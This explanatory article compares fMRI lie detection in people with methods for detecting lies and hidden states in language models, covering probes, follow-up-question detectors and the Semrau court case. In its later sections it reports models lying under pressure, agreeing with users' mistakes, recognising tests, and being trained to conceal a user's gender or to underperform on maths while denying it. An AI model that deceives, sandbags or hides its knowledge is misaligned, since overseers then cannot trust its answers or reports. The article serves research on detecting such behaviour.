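# Measuring the internal states of AI systems with only partial access to the model

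## What a brain scan of an AI system would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, then picks one and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The companies that build them, and the outside bodies that check them, often need to know more than what a model writes. They want to know whether a model that gives a wrong answer has the right one available, whether it behaves differently when it is being tested, and whether it pursues an aim that does not appear in its text. These are questions about internal states. Nobody can observe such a state directly, in a model or in a person, so the task is to find a proxy measure, which is a recordable quantity that varies with the state.

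Brain scanning is the obvious precedent. Researchers record electrical or magnetic signals from a person's head and infer something about what the person perceives, remembers or feels. How far this approach applies to language models depends first on what researchers can record inside them.

### From a sentence to the next word

When a language model is given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the next step, in which the model looks up each token in a large table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. From then on, the model works only with numbers.

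The lists pass through a stack of layers. The list that the model holds for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state, and researchers also call its numbers activations. Each layer computes two updates. One comes from a mechanism called attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens; the other comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's list separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a plain sum:

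new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

Each layer therefore adds to what the earlier layers computed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a modest-sized model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If the example sentence makes five tokens, Gaperon's layers produce 655,360 numbers before the model outputs a word. Attention gives each token access only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole sentence, and the model makes its prediction from that token's hidden state.

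To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. Each column yields a raw score for its token, called a logit (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The model then draws a token from this distribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls such models auto-regressive because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model itself produced.

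Some invented figures show what the last steps reveal. Say that "Canberra" receives a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.108. Their log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of those figures, are about −0.22 and −2.23. The difference between them, the log-odds, is about 2.0. Softmax divides every score by the same total, so the total drops out of the difference:

log-probability of A − log-probability of B = logit of A − logit of B

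An observer who sees the log-probabilities of two answers can therefore calculate the exact gap between their raw scores. The printed answer, "Canberra", doesn't show the size of that gap, because the model might have printed the same word if the two probabilities had been 0.51 and 0.49.

### What each level of access shows

Most people who use a model see the two ends of this path. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrowed three terms from software testing to describe how much of the middle an auditor can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the fixed numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier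 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, later sorted particular quantities into the same three levels. Laid along the path from sentence to word, the levels look roughly like this:

| Point on the path | Quantity | Lowest level that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The observer's own prompt | Black-box |
| Layers | Some of the activations | Grey-box |
| Layers | All activations, and the weights that produce them | White-box |
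| Final scores | Logits and log-probabilities | Grey-box |
| Output | The chosen tokens | Black-box |
| Output | The chain of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | Black-box, if the company releases it |

The middle level, grey-box access, is broad. It covers both an evaluator who receives a few log-probabilities and one who receives activations from several layers, although they can do very different things. The boundary between grey-box and white-box access also differs between the two papers. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, among the techniques that need white-box access or something close to it. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and say that only white-box access includes the freedom to redefine what the training rewards. It is therefore safer to ask which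 numbers an evaluator had than whether the access was called grey-box or white-box.

Casper and colleagues add two categories. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the results of internal tests. A side channel is a physical or timing trace that a computation leaves behind, such as electromagnetic emission. It differs from all of these kinds of access because no company grants it.

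Charnock and colleagues report that companies often give outside evaluators only black-box access. Companies have reason to limit access even to log-probabilities, because a recipient can use them to work out design details such as the length of the hidden states. How much access outsiders should get is a separate dispute.

### What brain scanners record in people

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that arise when many neurons fire together. *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (Warbrick, 2022), a review by an employee of an EEG manufacturer, explains that this measure is indirect because the signal weakens on its way through the brain and skull, and a pattern on the scalp does not determine which neurons produced it. EEG does follow changes within milliseconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead detects changes in blood oxygen. Active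 brain tissue needs more energy and draws in more oxygen-rich blood, which has a different magnetic signature from oxygen-poor blood. fMRI can locate the change to within less than a millimetre, but the blood responds seconds after the neurons do. This is so slow that one fMRI image captures the responses to as many as 20 words or so, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. The link between the blood signal and neural activity is also disputed. The Technical University of Munich's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025) reported that a stronger signal went with reduced activity in around 40 per cent of cases, but a later reanalysis of the same data attributed most of the mismatch to noisy estimates of oxygen use.

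An accurate reading can still be ambiguous. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to a related scanning method, gives the example of the amygdala, a brain region. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala does not show that a person is afraid. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental state from brain activity. Anyone who records numbers from a language model and concludes that the model "believes" something is making the same kind of inference.

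### The hope for an MRI of AI models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the aim of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, as an accurate MRI of AI models. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found, and scan it again, as doctors do with MRI. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic's own goal as reliable detection of most model problems by 2027. He has a stake in this forecast, because his company invests heavily in the research and, by his own account, hopes to gain a commercial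 advantage from it.

Amodei attached the condition that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results, because the scan is useful only as an independent check. A model trained to produce good readings might learn to produce them without any change in the tendency the readings were supposed to reveal.

The medical comparison fits some parts of the problem badly. A brain scanner picks up a weak or delayed trace of what neurons do, whereas the owner of a model can record every activation exactly, run the same sentence again, and change a number to see what happens. Anthropic made this kind of change in Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers strengthened one internal pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

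The model's owner does not know what the numbers inside it mean. Amodei describes the view inside a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, Anthropic's researchers had identified over 30 million "features", which are combinations of neurons that match concepts a person can recognise. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found about 3 per cent of the concepts at best, and a list of concepts would not by itself be enough to tell when a model is lying.

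An outsider lacks most of the numbers as well as their meaning. Measuring a closed model therefore looks more like EEG with a few electrodes than like an MRI, because the observer has only a handful of channels and must guess what produced the signal.

### Four causes of one false answer

Suppose now that the model completes the example sentence with "Sydney". This false answer has at least four possible explanations. The model may be lying, which means it has the correct answer available and gives another. It may be mistaken, because training left it with the wrong city. It may be playing a character who would say "Sydney". Or it may be guessing, in which case no answer stood out and the random draw happened to fall on this one. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. The paper also distinguishes lies from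 falsehoods that a model has copied from its training text, and notes that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, borders on lying.

A set of proxy measures is differentiated if the measures respond differently to these causes, so that the pattern across them points to one cause. For example, an evaluator could ask the same question again in a neutral setting. The model should answer "Canberra" if its original answer was a lie or role-play, and "Sydney" again if it was an error. The log-odds between the two cities in that setting should be near zero for a guess and further from zero for the other causes. To separate lies from role-play, the evaluator needs another test, such as instructing the model to drop the character. Even this may fail, since a model that is lying could keep lying. These expectations follow from the definitions, and experiments are needed to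 check whether real measurements match them.

The record so far is discouraging. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on three open models. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label, such as "lie", from a recorded signal, in this case the activations. The language models answered yes-or-no questions both as the ordinary assistant and in the role of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses. On the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes told true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.)

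In that comparison, however, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put both true and false answers after the same character instruction. One probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing.

The team then looked for what the probes had detected instead of truth. In one test, the prompt asked for a simple sum and told the model to put the result in square brackets. The researchers compared how the probes rated a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. All but one of the older probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate the correctly formatted wrong answer as more truthful. Much of what they had measured was apparently compliance with instructions. The remaining probe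 scored well on this test, but its ratings were reversed on other tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on examples in which obedience conflicted with truth. It scored 0.976 with the shared character instruction and a perfect 1.000 on the sum test. They acknowledge that the sum test result is weak evidence, because they had built the training data to remove the confusion it tests for. The 0.976 is better evidence, though it comes from short, single-question exchanges with models of at most 70 billion weights. The probe also does not separate the four causes. The team counts any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, so role-play is lying by definition. They also excluded honest errors by discarding every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

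### The states one might want to read

Besides lying, evaluators would like to detect belief, intent, concealed knowledge, confidence, awareness of being tested, and perhaps something like emotion. These words come from human psychology, and their meanings become hard to pin down when applied to a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), treats this as the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. Testing a detector requires ground truth, meaning examples whose real state is known independently, and the paper argues that the field does not have enough of them.

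A model's beliefs are hard to define because a prompt can change them. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think it is more accurate to say that the prompt changed what Gemini believed than that Gemini was lying. Von Klinski and colleagues deal with this by defining a "default belief" as the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently over five samples when nothing in the prompt rewards a lie. This definition makes belief measurable, but someone studying what a model believes in the middle of a long role-play may want a different one.

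Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of intent from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden, because it has learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. AI evaluators worry about cases like the poker player's, but a trained habit can look much the same from the outside. Evaluators can look for the difference by changing the circumstances. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit. Evaluators can similarly vary what a model has reason to think about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

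To show that a model is concealing knowledge, researchers must show both that it has the information and that it is withholding it. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain trigger appears, the model may still represent the answer as false. It may instead have learned, as Smith and colleagues point out, that the trigger changes which answer is right, in which case it isn't concealing anything.

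Log-odds measure how likely words are to come next, which can depend on the task the prompt sets up, so confidence is harder to measure with them than it looks. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models a prompt with a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with several examples of such answers. The models then assigned a higher probability to the next false answer than to the true one.

Measuring whether a model is aware of being tested can affect the result. Smith and colleagues showed several models the prompts from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty, and asked whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered that they were not. When asked a less pointed question, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher as the prompts' probable author. But the question may have raised the idea of a test, so the reply does not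 establish what the model had registered before being asked.

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "emotion" applies to a model at all, and a model's self-reports cannot settle the question. Amodei distrusts these reports because developers might accidentally train models to pretend to be fine.

### Six questions for any measurement

When targets are this loosely defined, it is easy to overestimate what an instrument detects. Anyone judging a proposed measurement of a brain or a model can ask six questions about it.

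1. Which state do the researchers mean to detect? A detector of false statements, a detector of lies and a detector of deceptive intent have different jobs.
2. What did they record, and what level of access did that take?
3. How do they know the true state? If the only evidence of lying is that someone told the model to lie, the label may describe the instruction better than the state.
4. What does the reading add to the visible text? In the first comparison by von Klinski and colleagues, anyone who read the prompts could have labelled every answer correctly without a probe.
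5. Does the reading separate the state from others that resemble it, as a lie resembles an error, a role or a guess?
6. Does it hold on models it was not fitted to, and does it hold when someone gains from a false reading? Human scanning gives reason for caution on both points. Scientific American describes a system that reconstructs the gist of a story from fMRI scans of the listener. It had to learn each participant's brain separately, from 16 hours of scanning, and when participants silently told themselves a different story, its output turned to gibberish.

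## Human brain scans used as lie detectors

Researchers have tried for years to detect lies with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and at least two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, have offered it as a service. The human case should be easy, because people clearly have beliefs and can lie about them, and experimenters can ask volunteers what they meant to do. The method has still failed in court and against people who resisted it, mostly for reasons that have little to do with brains.

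### From instructed lies to a classifier

In a study of this kind, the experimenter must already know the true answers. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and about general knowledge. The next day they lay in a scanner and answered 120 yes-or-no questions based on it by pressing one of two buttons. Two seconds before each question, they saw an instruction on the screen to lie or to tell the truth, with each instruction used for half of the questions. Trials were separated by 8 to 12 seconds, which gave the slow blood response time to develop.

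Researchers then average the signal separately over the lies and the true answers, and look for brain regions where the two averages differ. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, even studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another, although most found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when people deceived or concealed something.

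A difference between averages does not show whether a particular person lied, so researchers train a classifier on recordings with known labels and test it on recordings they held back. *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* did this with 32 people. The classifier used functional connections, which measure how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. It labelled 82.8 per cent of cases correctly, with 85.9 per cent for lies and 79.7 per cent for true answers. The researchers tried different numbers of connections and reported the best result, which used 17. Choosing the best result in this way tends to inflate the measured accuracy. Participants also took longer to lie, at 0.95 seconds on average against 0.68 for the truth. Response times alone would therefore have helped distinguish lies from true answers, and part of what the classifier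 detected may have been effort.

Other laboratories have claimed accuracy of 90 per cent or more. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that such figures come from controlled conditions with willing and fairly relaxed subjects. In Inverse's *2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test*, Giorgio Ganis, a psychologist who has tested these methods, put laboratory accuracy in the high 80s. He added that fMRI was not reliably better at detecting lies than cheaper measures such as skin conductance, which tracks sweating.

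The labels are also a problem. A participant who presses "no" because the screen said to lie isn't deceiving anyone, since the experimenter wrote the instruction and knows the answer. On every trial labelled a lie, the participant is also following an unusual instruction, so the labels don't separate the two. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same problem in probes for language models.

### Subjects who resist

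*Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people could defeat lie detection by brain scan. It used a concealed information test, in which an examiner presents several items and looks for a distinctive response to the one that has special meaning for the subject. In a criminal case, that item might be a detail that only someone involved would recognise. When the volunteers cooperated, activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex was enough to detect deception in every individual. When they used covert mental countermeasures, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and the previously robust difference between deceptive and honest responses across the whole group disappeared.

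A later experiment by Ganis and other researchers found a smaller loss, which Inverse reported as 20 per cent. The results suggested that whole-brain analyses may resist countermeasures better than analyses of a few chosen regions. But the weakness is partly built into the method, because the test depends on one item standing out from the rest and the subject has some control over what stands out.

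People can also resist a brain scan in cruder ways. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* distinguishes people who spoil a recording with noise, for instance by moving, from people who don't do the mental task properly. An examiner can usually spot the noise, because that person's data look much worse than everyone else's, but half-hearted performance is harder to notice. Such resistance matters especially for lie detection because the people an examiner most wants to catch have the strongest reason to resist, while laboratory volunteers have almost none.

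### United States v. Semrau

In 2012, an American federal appeals court had to decide whether a jury should hear about such a test. Prosecutors had accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies providing psychiatric care to nursing home patients, of fraudulently billing the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. ABA Journal's *In Case of First Impression, 6th Circuit Nixes Lie-Detecting MRI* reported that he wanted to show the jury an fMRI result indicating that he was generally truthful when he said he had acted in good faith. His expert, Steven Laken, had patented his own version of the test and, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*, put its accuracy at 86 to 97 per cent based on laboratory studies.

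Magistrate Judge Tu Pham recommended excluding the evidence for two reasons, according to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*. He thought the test lacked the scientific reliability that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires of expert testimony, and that under Rule 403 it would prejudice the jury more than inform them. The trial court excluded the test, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts. Judge Stranch (2012), writing for a unanimous appeals court, upheld both the exclusion and the conviction in the first ruling of its kind in any jurisdiction.

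The appeals court objected that researchers had not fully examined the technology in real-world settings, and that Semrau's own test differed from those in the published studies. The laboratory figures therefore did not describe his test. *The new lie detector test* (2012), a legal blog's account of the case, adds that the trial court considered the error rate too high even in the research that favoured the method. The prosecution also had not known about the test beforehand. A defendant tested without the prosecution's knowledge risks little, because he can keep an unfavourable result to himself.

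*fMRI and Lie Detection*, from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, records that a Maryland judge had refused similar evidence in a murder trial a month earlier because scientists did not generally accept the method. Neither ruling settled the question permanently. In a passage quoted in Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the court in Semrau accepted that the balance under Rule 403 may change as the science advances.

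### Why a sign of lying may not show a lie

Suppose that the measurement itself were perfect, and that some region really did become active when people lied. An examiner would still be making a reverse inference, from the activity back to the mental state. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, argued that this inference is not logically valid but can still provide some evidence. How much it provides depends on selectivity, meaning how rarely the region becomes active for other reasons. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

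P(lie | signal) = P(signal | lie) × P(lie) ÷ P(signal)

The last term covers every way the signal can arise, including effort, surprise and conflict between two possible answers. If these are common, even a signal that nearly always accompanies lying is poor evidence of a lie.

In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to The New York Times to dispute an article's claim that people literally love their iPhones, which was based on brain scans showing activity in the insular cortex. They objected that this region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, and that in studies of decision making it is more often linked to negative emotions than to positive ones.

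Bayes' rule also contains P(lie), the share of answers that are lies before anyone looks at a scan. Take an invented signal that appears in 80 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of honest answers, and apply it to 10,000 answers:

| | Half of answers are lies | One answer in 100 is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 5,000 | 100 |
| Lies with the signal | 4,000 | 80 |
| Honest answers with the signal | 500 | 990 |
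| Share of signals that come from lies | 89% | 7% |

In both columns, the signal multiplies the odds of a lie by eight, which is 80 per cent divided by 10 per cent. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 8 to 99. Laboratory studies such as *Sex, Lies and fMRI* belong in the first column because the experimenter decides that half of the answers will be lies. Screening a large, mostly honest workforce belongs in the second. If the classifier trained on 32 people kept its laboratory error rates in such screening, about 4 per cent of its positive readings would be correct.

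Semrau relied on a negative reading, and the same arithmetic applies to it. The invented signal is absent in 20 per cent of lies and 90 per cent of honest answers. If the other evidence had made a juror 90 per cent sure that the defendant was lying, a scan showing no signal should lower that to 67 per cent. This assumes a cooperative subject. If countermeasures made the signal as rare in lies as in honest answers, the scan should not change the juror's mind.

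### Repeating the measurement

A test of an individual should also give roughly the same result twice. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, examined this for scans taken while people perform a task. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close to 1 if differences between people persist from one session to the next and close to 0 if they do not. For two sessions it is

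ICC = (B − E) ÷ (B + E)

where B measures how much people differ from one another and E how much their scores shift unpredictably between sessions. Elliott and colleagues cite 0.6 as the minimum for good reliability and 0.9 as the recommended level for interpreting one person's result. At 0.9, B is 19 times as large as E.

The team gathered the published estimates and found an average of 0.397, at which B is only 2.3 times E. That average comes from experiments whose researchers reported every coefficient they had calculated. Where researchers reported only coefficients above some threshold, the average was 0.705, so a reader of those papers alone would have thought the method much more reliable than it was. Elliott and colleagues also analysed two newer datasets, in which 45 people and 20 people had repeated their scans some months apart on modern machines. Across 11 common tasks, the reliability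 of activity in the region each task was meant to engage ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

Elliott and colleagues trace the problem to the tasks, which experimenters designed to produce the same response in everyone. Such tasks leave little stable difference between people to measure. All 11 tasks produced the expected activity when the researchers averaged over the group. The scanners were not at fault, since measurements of brain anatomy from the same people were very stable, with coefficients of about 0.94 or more for average cortical thickness.

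None of the 11 tasks was a lie-detection test. An examiner who compares a person's answers only with that person's other answers also depends less on stable differences between people. The findings count most heavily against applying a threshold from a group of volunteers to a stranger. Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable*, replied that reliability depends on what one measures. Elliott and colleagues had allowed for this in their paper, recommending patterns across the whole brain over averages from single regions, and more data per person.

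Even a single set of brain scans can yield different answers, depending on who analyses it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk, and asked whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams that found a significant effect was 84 per cent for one hypothesis, about 6 per cent for three, and between 21 and 37 per cent for the other five. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent.

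Much of the disagreement arose late in the process, as teams with very similar intermediate brain maps still reached opposite verdicts. Some teams had made plain errors, such as using statistical models that failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from activity caused by the task in general. Researchers who bet on the outcome in a prediction market, including those who had analysed the data themselves, overestimated how many teams would report significant effects. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found consistent activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, which was more agreement than the teams' verdicts suggested. A court that hears one expert present one analysis does not get the benefit of pooling. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) write in *HCP Multi-Pipeline* that the causes of this variability remain unsettled. They published the results of 24 typical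 methods of analysis on 1,080 people so that others could investigate it.

### Reading content instead of lies

Other researchers try to recover what a person is thinking about rather than judge whether the person is honest. The best-known example is the story decoder that Scientific American described, which Jerry Tang and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers use many hours of a participant's scans to fit a model that predicts how that person's brain will respond to a given string of words. A language model then proposes continuations of the story, and the decoder keeps those whose predicted responses best match the recorded brain activity.

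The method needs the participant's cooperation during both the long training and the reading itself, though the training burden may shrink. *Through their eyes* describes an image decoder that researchers trained on some people's scans and applied to others after aligning their brain activity. This decoder worked less well than one trained on the participant's own data. On one measure of how well the reconstructed image matched the original, the first participant's score fell from 0.82 to 0.65.

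*Mind captioning*, a more recent project, generates written descriptions of videos that people watch or recall. The paper calls its method an interpretive interface and cautions against treating the text as a literal reconstruction of mental content. Even a far better decoder would not be a lie detector, because a person telling a false story also has that story in mind.

### What scans do establish

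Defenders of brain imaging can fairly say that it was never designed to detect lies. Henson (2006) describes a use he calls forward inference, in which researchers scan people performing two tasks to help decide between a theory that both tasks involve the same mental process and a theory that they involve different ones. If the patterns of activity differ in kind, that counts in favour of the theory with two processes. Researchers don't have to infer a mental state from activity in a particular region or judge an individual.

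Well-defined mental tasks are also easier to decode than lies. In *Thought experiment*, Wegrzyn, Aust and colleagues (2018) tried to decode which of several tasks, including producing language, imagining movement and resting, one person was performing in the scanner. The person cooperated, the options were few and known in advance, and the experimenter knew which task came when. The purpose was clinical, since doctors have to diagnose individual patients.

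Group studies have also made progress on deception by using better designs than instructed lying. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, participants played a game in which they could choose whether to lie to another player. Some told the truth because they expected the other player to disbelieve it. The paper counted this as deception and concluded that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the message is true. In a replication, *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) found that deceptive intentions went with more activity in several regions, whether the message was true or false. This is better evidence about intent than studies of instructed lies can give. One of the more active regions, the right temporoparietal junction, is also involved in working out what other people think, which honest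 players have reason to do too.

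## Questioning the model: follow-up questions and self-reports

Interviewing a model costs little and needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send it text and read its replies. Unlike when questioning a person, the examiner can return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different question, and the model keeps no memory of the first attempt. Asking a model directly whether it has lied is of little use, though. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when the researchers asked this. When they asked it other follow-up questions, it stood by its false answers more than 80 per cent of the time, although nobody had told it to.

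### Forty-eight questions after a suspected lie

The team therefore asked about other things. Their detector takes a conversation that ends in a suspected lie, adds one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions and records the answer. It then returns to the point just after the suspected lie and adds the next question, so no answer can influence another. Twenty-four of the questions concern lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. Fourteen are ambiguous or meaningless, including one that asks the model to pick randomly between yes and no and one in an invented language.

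The 48 answers become a list of ones and zeros. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, turns the list into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

Each x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to examples labelled as lies or true answers. To create these examples, they kept only questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly under an ordinary prompt, then told it to lie or to be honest. They collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 true answers, and used 70 per cent of them to fit the classifier. An examiner can apply the finished detector without knowing the correct answer or seeing the activations.

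The classifier worked almost perfectly on new questions of the same kind. The more surprising result was how well it transferred, without any refitting, to other models and other sorts of lie:

| What differed from the training examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New topics | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 lying about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3, four versions trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
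| LLaMA-30B, four versions trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 lying to achieve a goal | 0.76 |
| A model agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The goal-directed lies are the closest to those that evaluators worry about. The prompts for 52 role-play scenarios gave GPT-3.5 a motive to lie but did not tell it to. In one, it played a pet-shop salesperson with a quota to meet and an unhealthy breed of dog to sell. The honest answers came from versions of the scenarios without the motive, so some of the 0.76 may reflect differences in the situations the prompts described.

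When the model agreed with a user's mistake, the detector did slightly worse than guessing. Its AUROC rose to 0.74 when the researchers replaced each yes or no with the log-odds between the two words, but this requires grey-box access. To use the detector, someone must also choose the score above which a statement counts as a lie, and AUROC does not reflect how hard that is. Some settings needed a different cut-off from the rest, and finding it requires labelled examples, which an outsider facing an unfamiliar model will not have.

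### Why an unrelated question can carry a signal

The paper leaves open why the ambiguous questions work across different models. A partial answer is that the model's reply to a follow-up question depends on the whole conversation, including the lie and what came before it. If that text makes the speaker look like a liar, the most likely next word may change even when the question has nothing to do with the lie. On this account, the detector measures what kind of speaker the model is writing as, and the truth of a particular sentence matters only indirectly.

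Several of the paper's checks fit this account. Across a range of prompts, the detector's score correlated strongly (between 0.84 and 0.96) with the model's chance of lying in later answers. The detector raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but had not yet lied. It missed lies when the model had lied and was then told to be truthful for the rest of the conversation.

The researchers also replaced truthful models' correct answers with wrong ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, which is some evidence that it can distinguish lies from errors. Few instruments can do this. However, the researchers inserted these errors, and a model's own mistakes might look different.

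If the detector measures a general disposition, it should struggle with a model that lies about one thing and is honest about everything else. The results for separate groups of questions are consistent with this. On goal-directed lies, a version that used only the factual questions scored 0.53, because a salesperson who lies about a dog has no reason to give false answers to factual questions about Venezuela. A version that used only the ambiguous questions scored 0.62 on the same lies, and 0.81 with log-odds.

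All of this is an early result, from models that companies have long since replaced.

### Tests on newer models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the method at the UK's AI Security Institute. They used log-odds from 50 unrelated questions and refitted the classifier for every model they studied, which should have made the task easier. They first tested the method on prompted lies by 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. Each model answered trivia questions that it could get right under a neutral prompt. It was given either one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that pushed it to lie through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. Half of the lying prompts also instructed the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The method worked well on these lies and tended to do better on more capable models.

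Cooney and colleagues then trained two 27-billion-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family to lie. They made 13 model organisms this way, which are models given a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test their instruments on them. One assumed that the user was a woman and chose feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied doing so.

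The unrelated questions failed on these trained lies. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, fell from 0.85 for prompted lies on the same underlying models to 0.50, which is chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62. The detector therefore still tended slightly to score lies above honest answers, but the cut-off, which the researchers had set so that 1 per cent of ordinary answers would trigger the detector, no longer separated the two.

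The training may not have caused the poor results. Cooney and colleagues also gave the original models a prompt that described the gender secret, with no further training, and the unrelated questions again did little better than chance. The narrowness of the lie is a more likely cause, since a model with one secret can answer everything else as an honest model would. The method had also performed near chance in many settings of Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of prompted and trained lies.

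These tests have better ground truth than most. Smith and colleagues had warned that a model trained to answer falsely may not be concealing anything. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them. For their own organisms, Cooney and colleagues kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The newer of the two Qwen models acted on the gender it had learned in 78 per cent of these tasks.

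Another model read the reasoning and judged whether the organism was lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, far better than that of the unrelated questions. But the filter made this task easier, because the researchers had discarded every lie that left no written trace.

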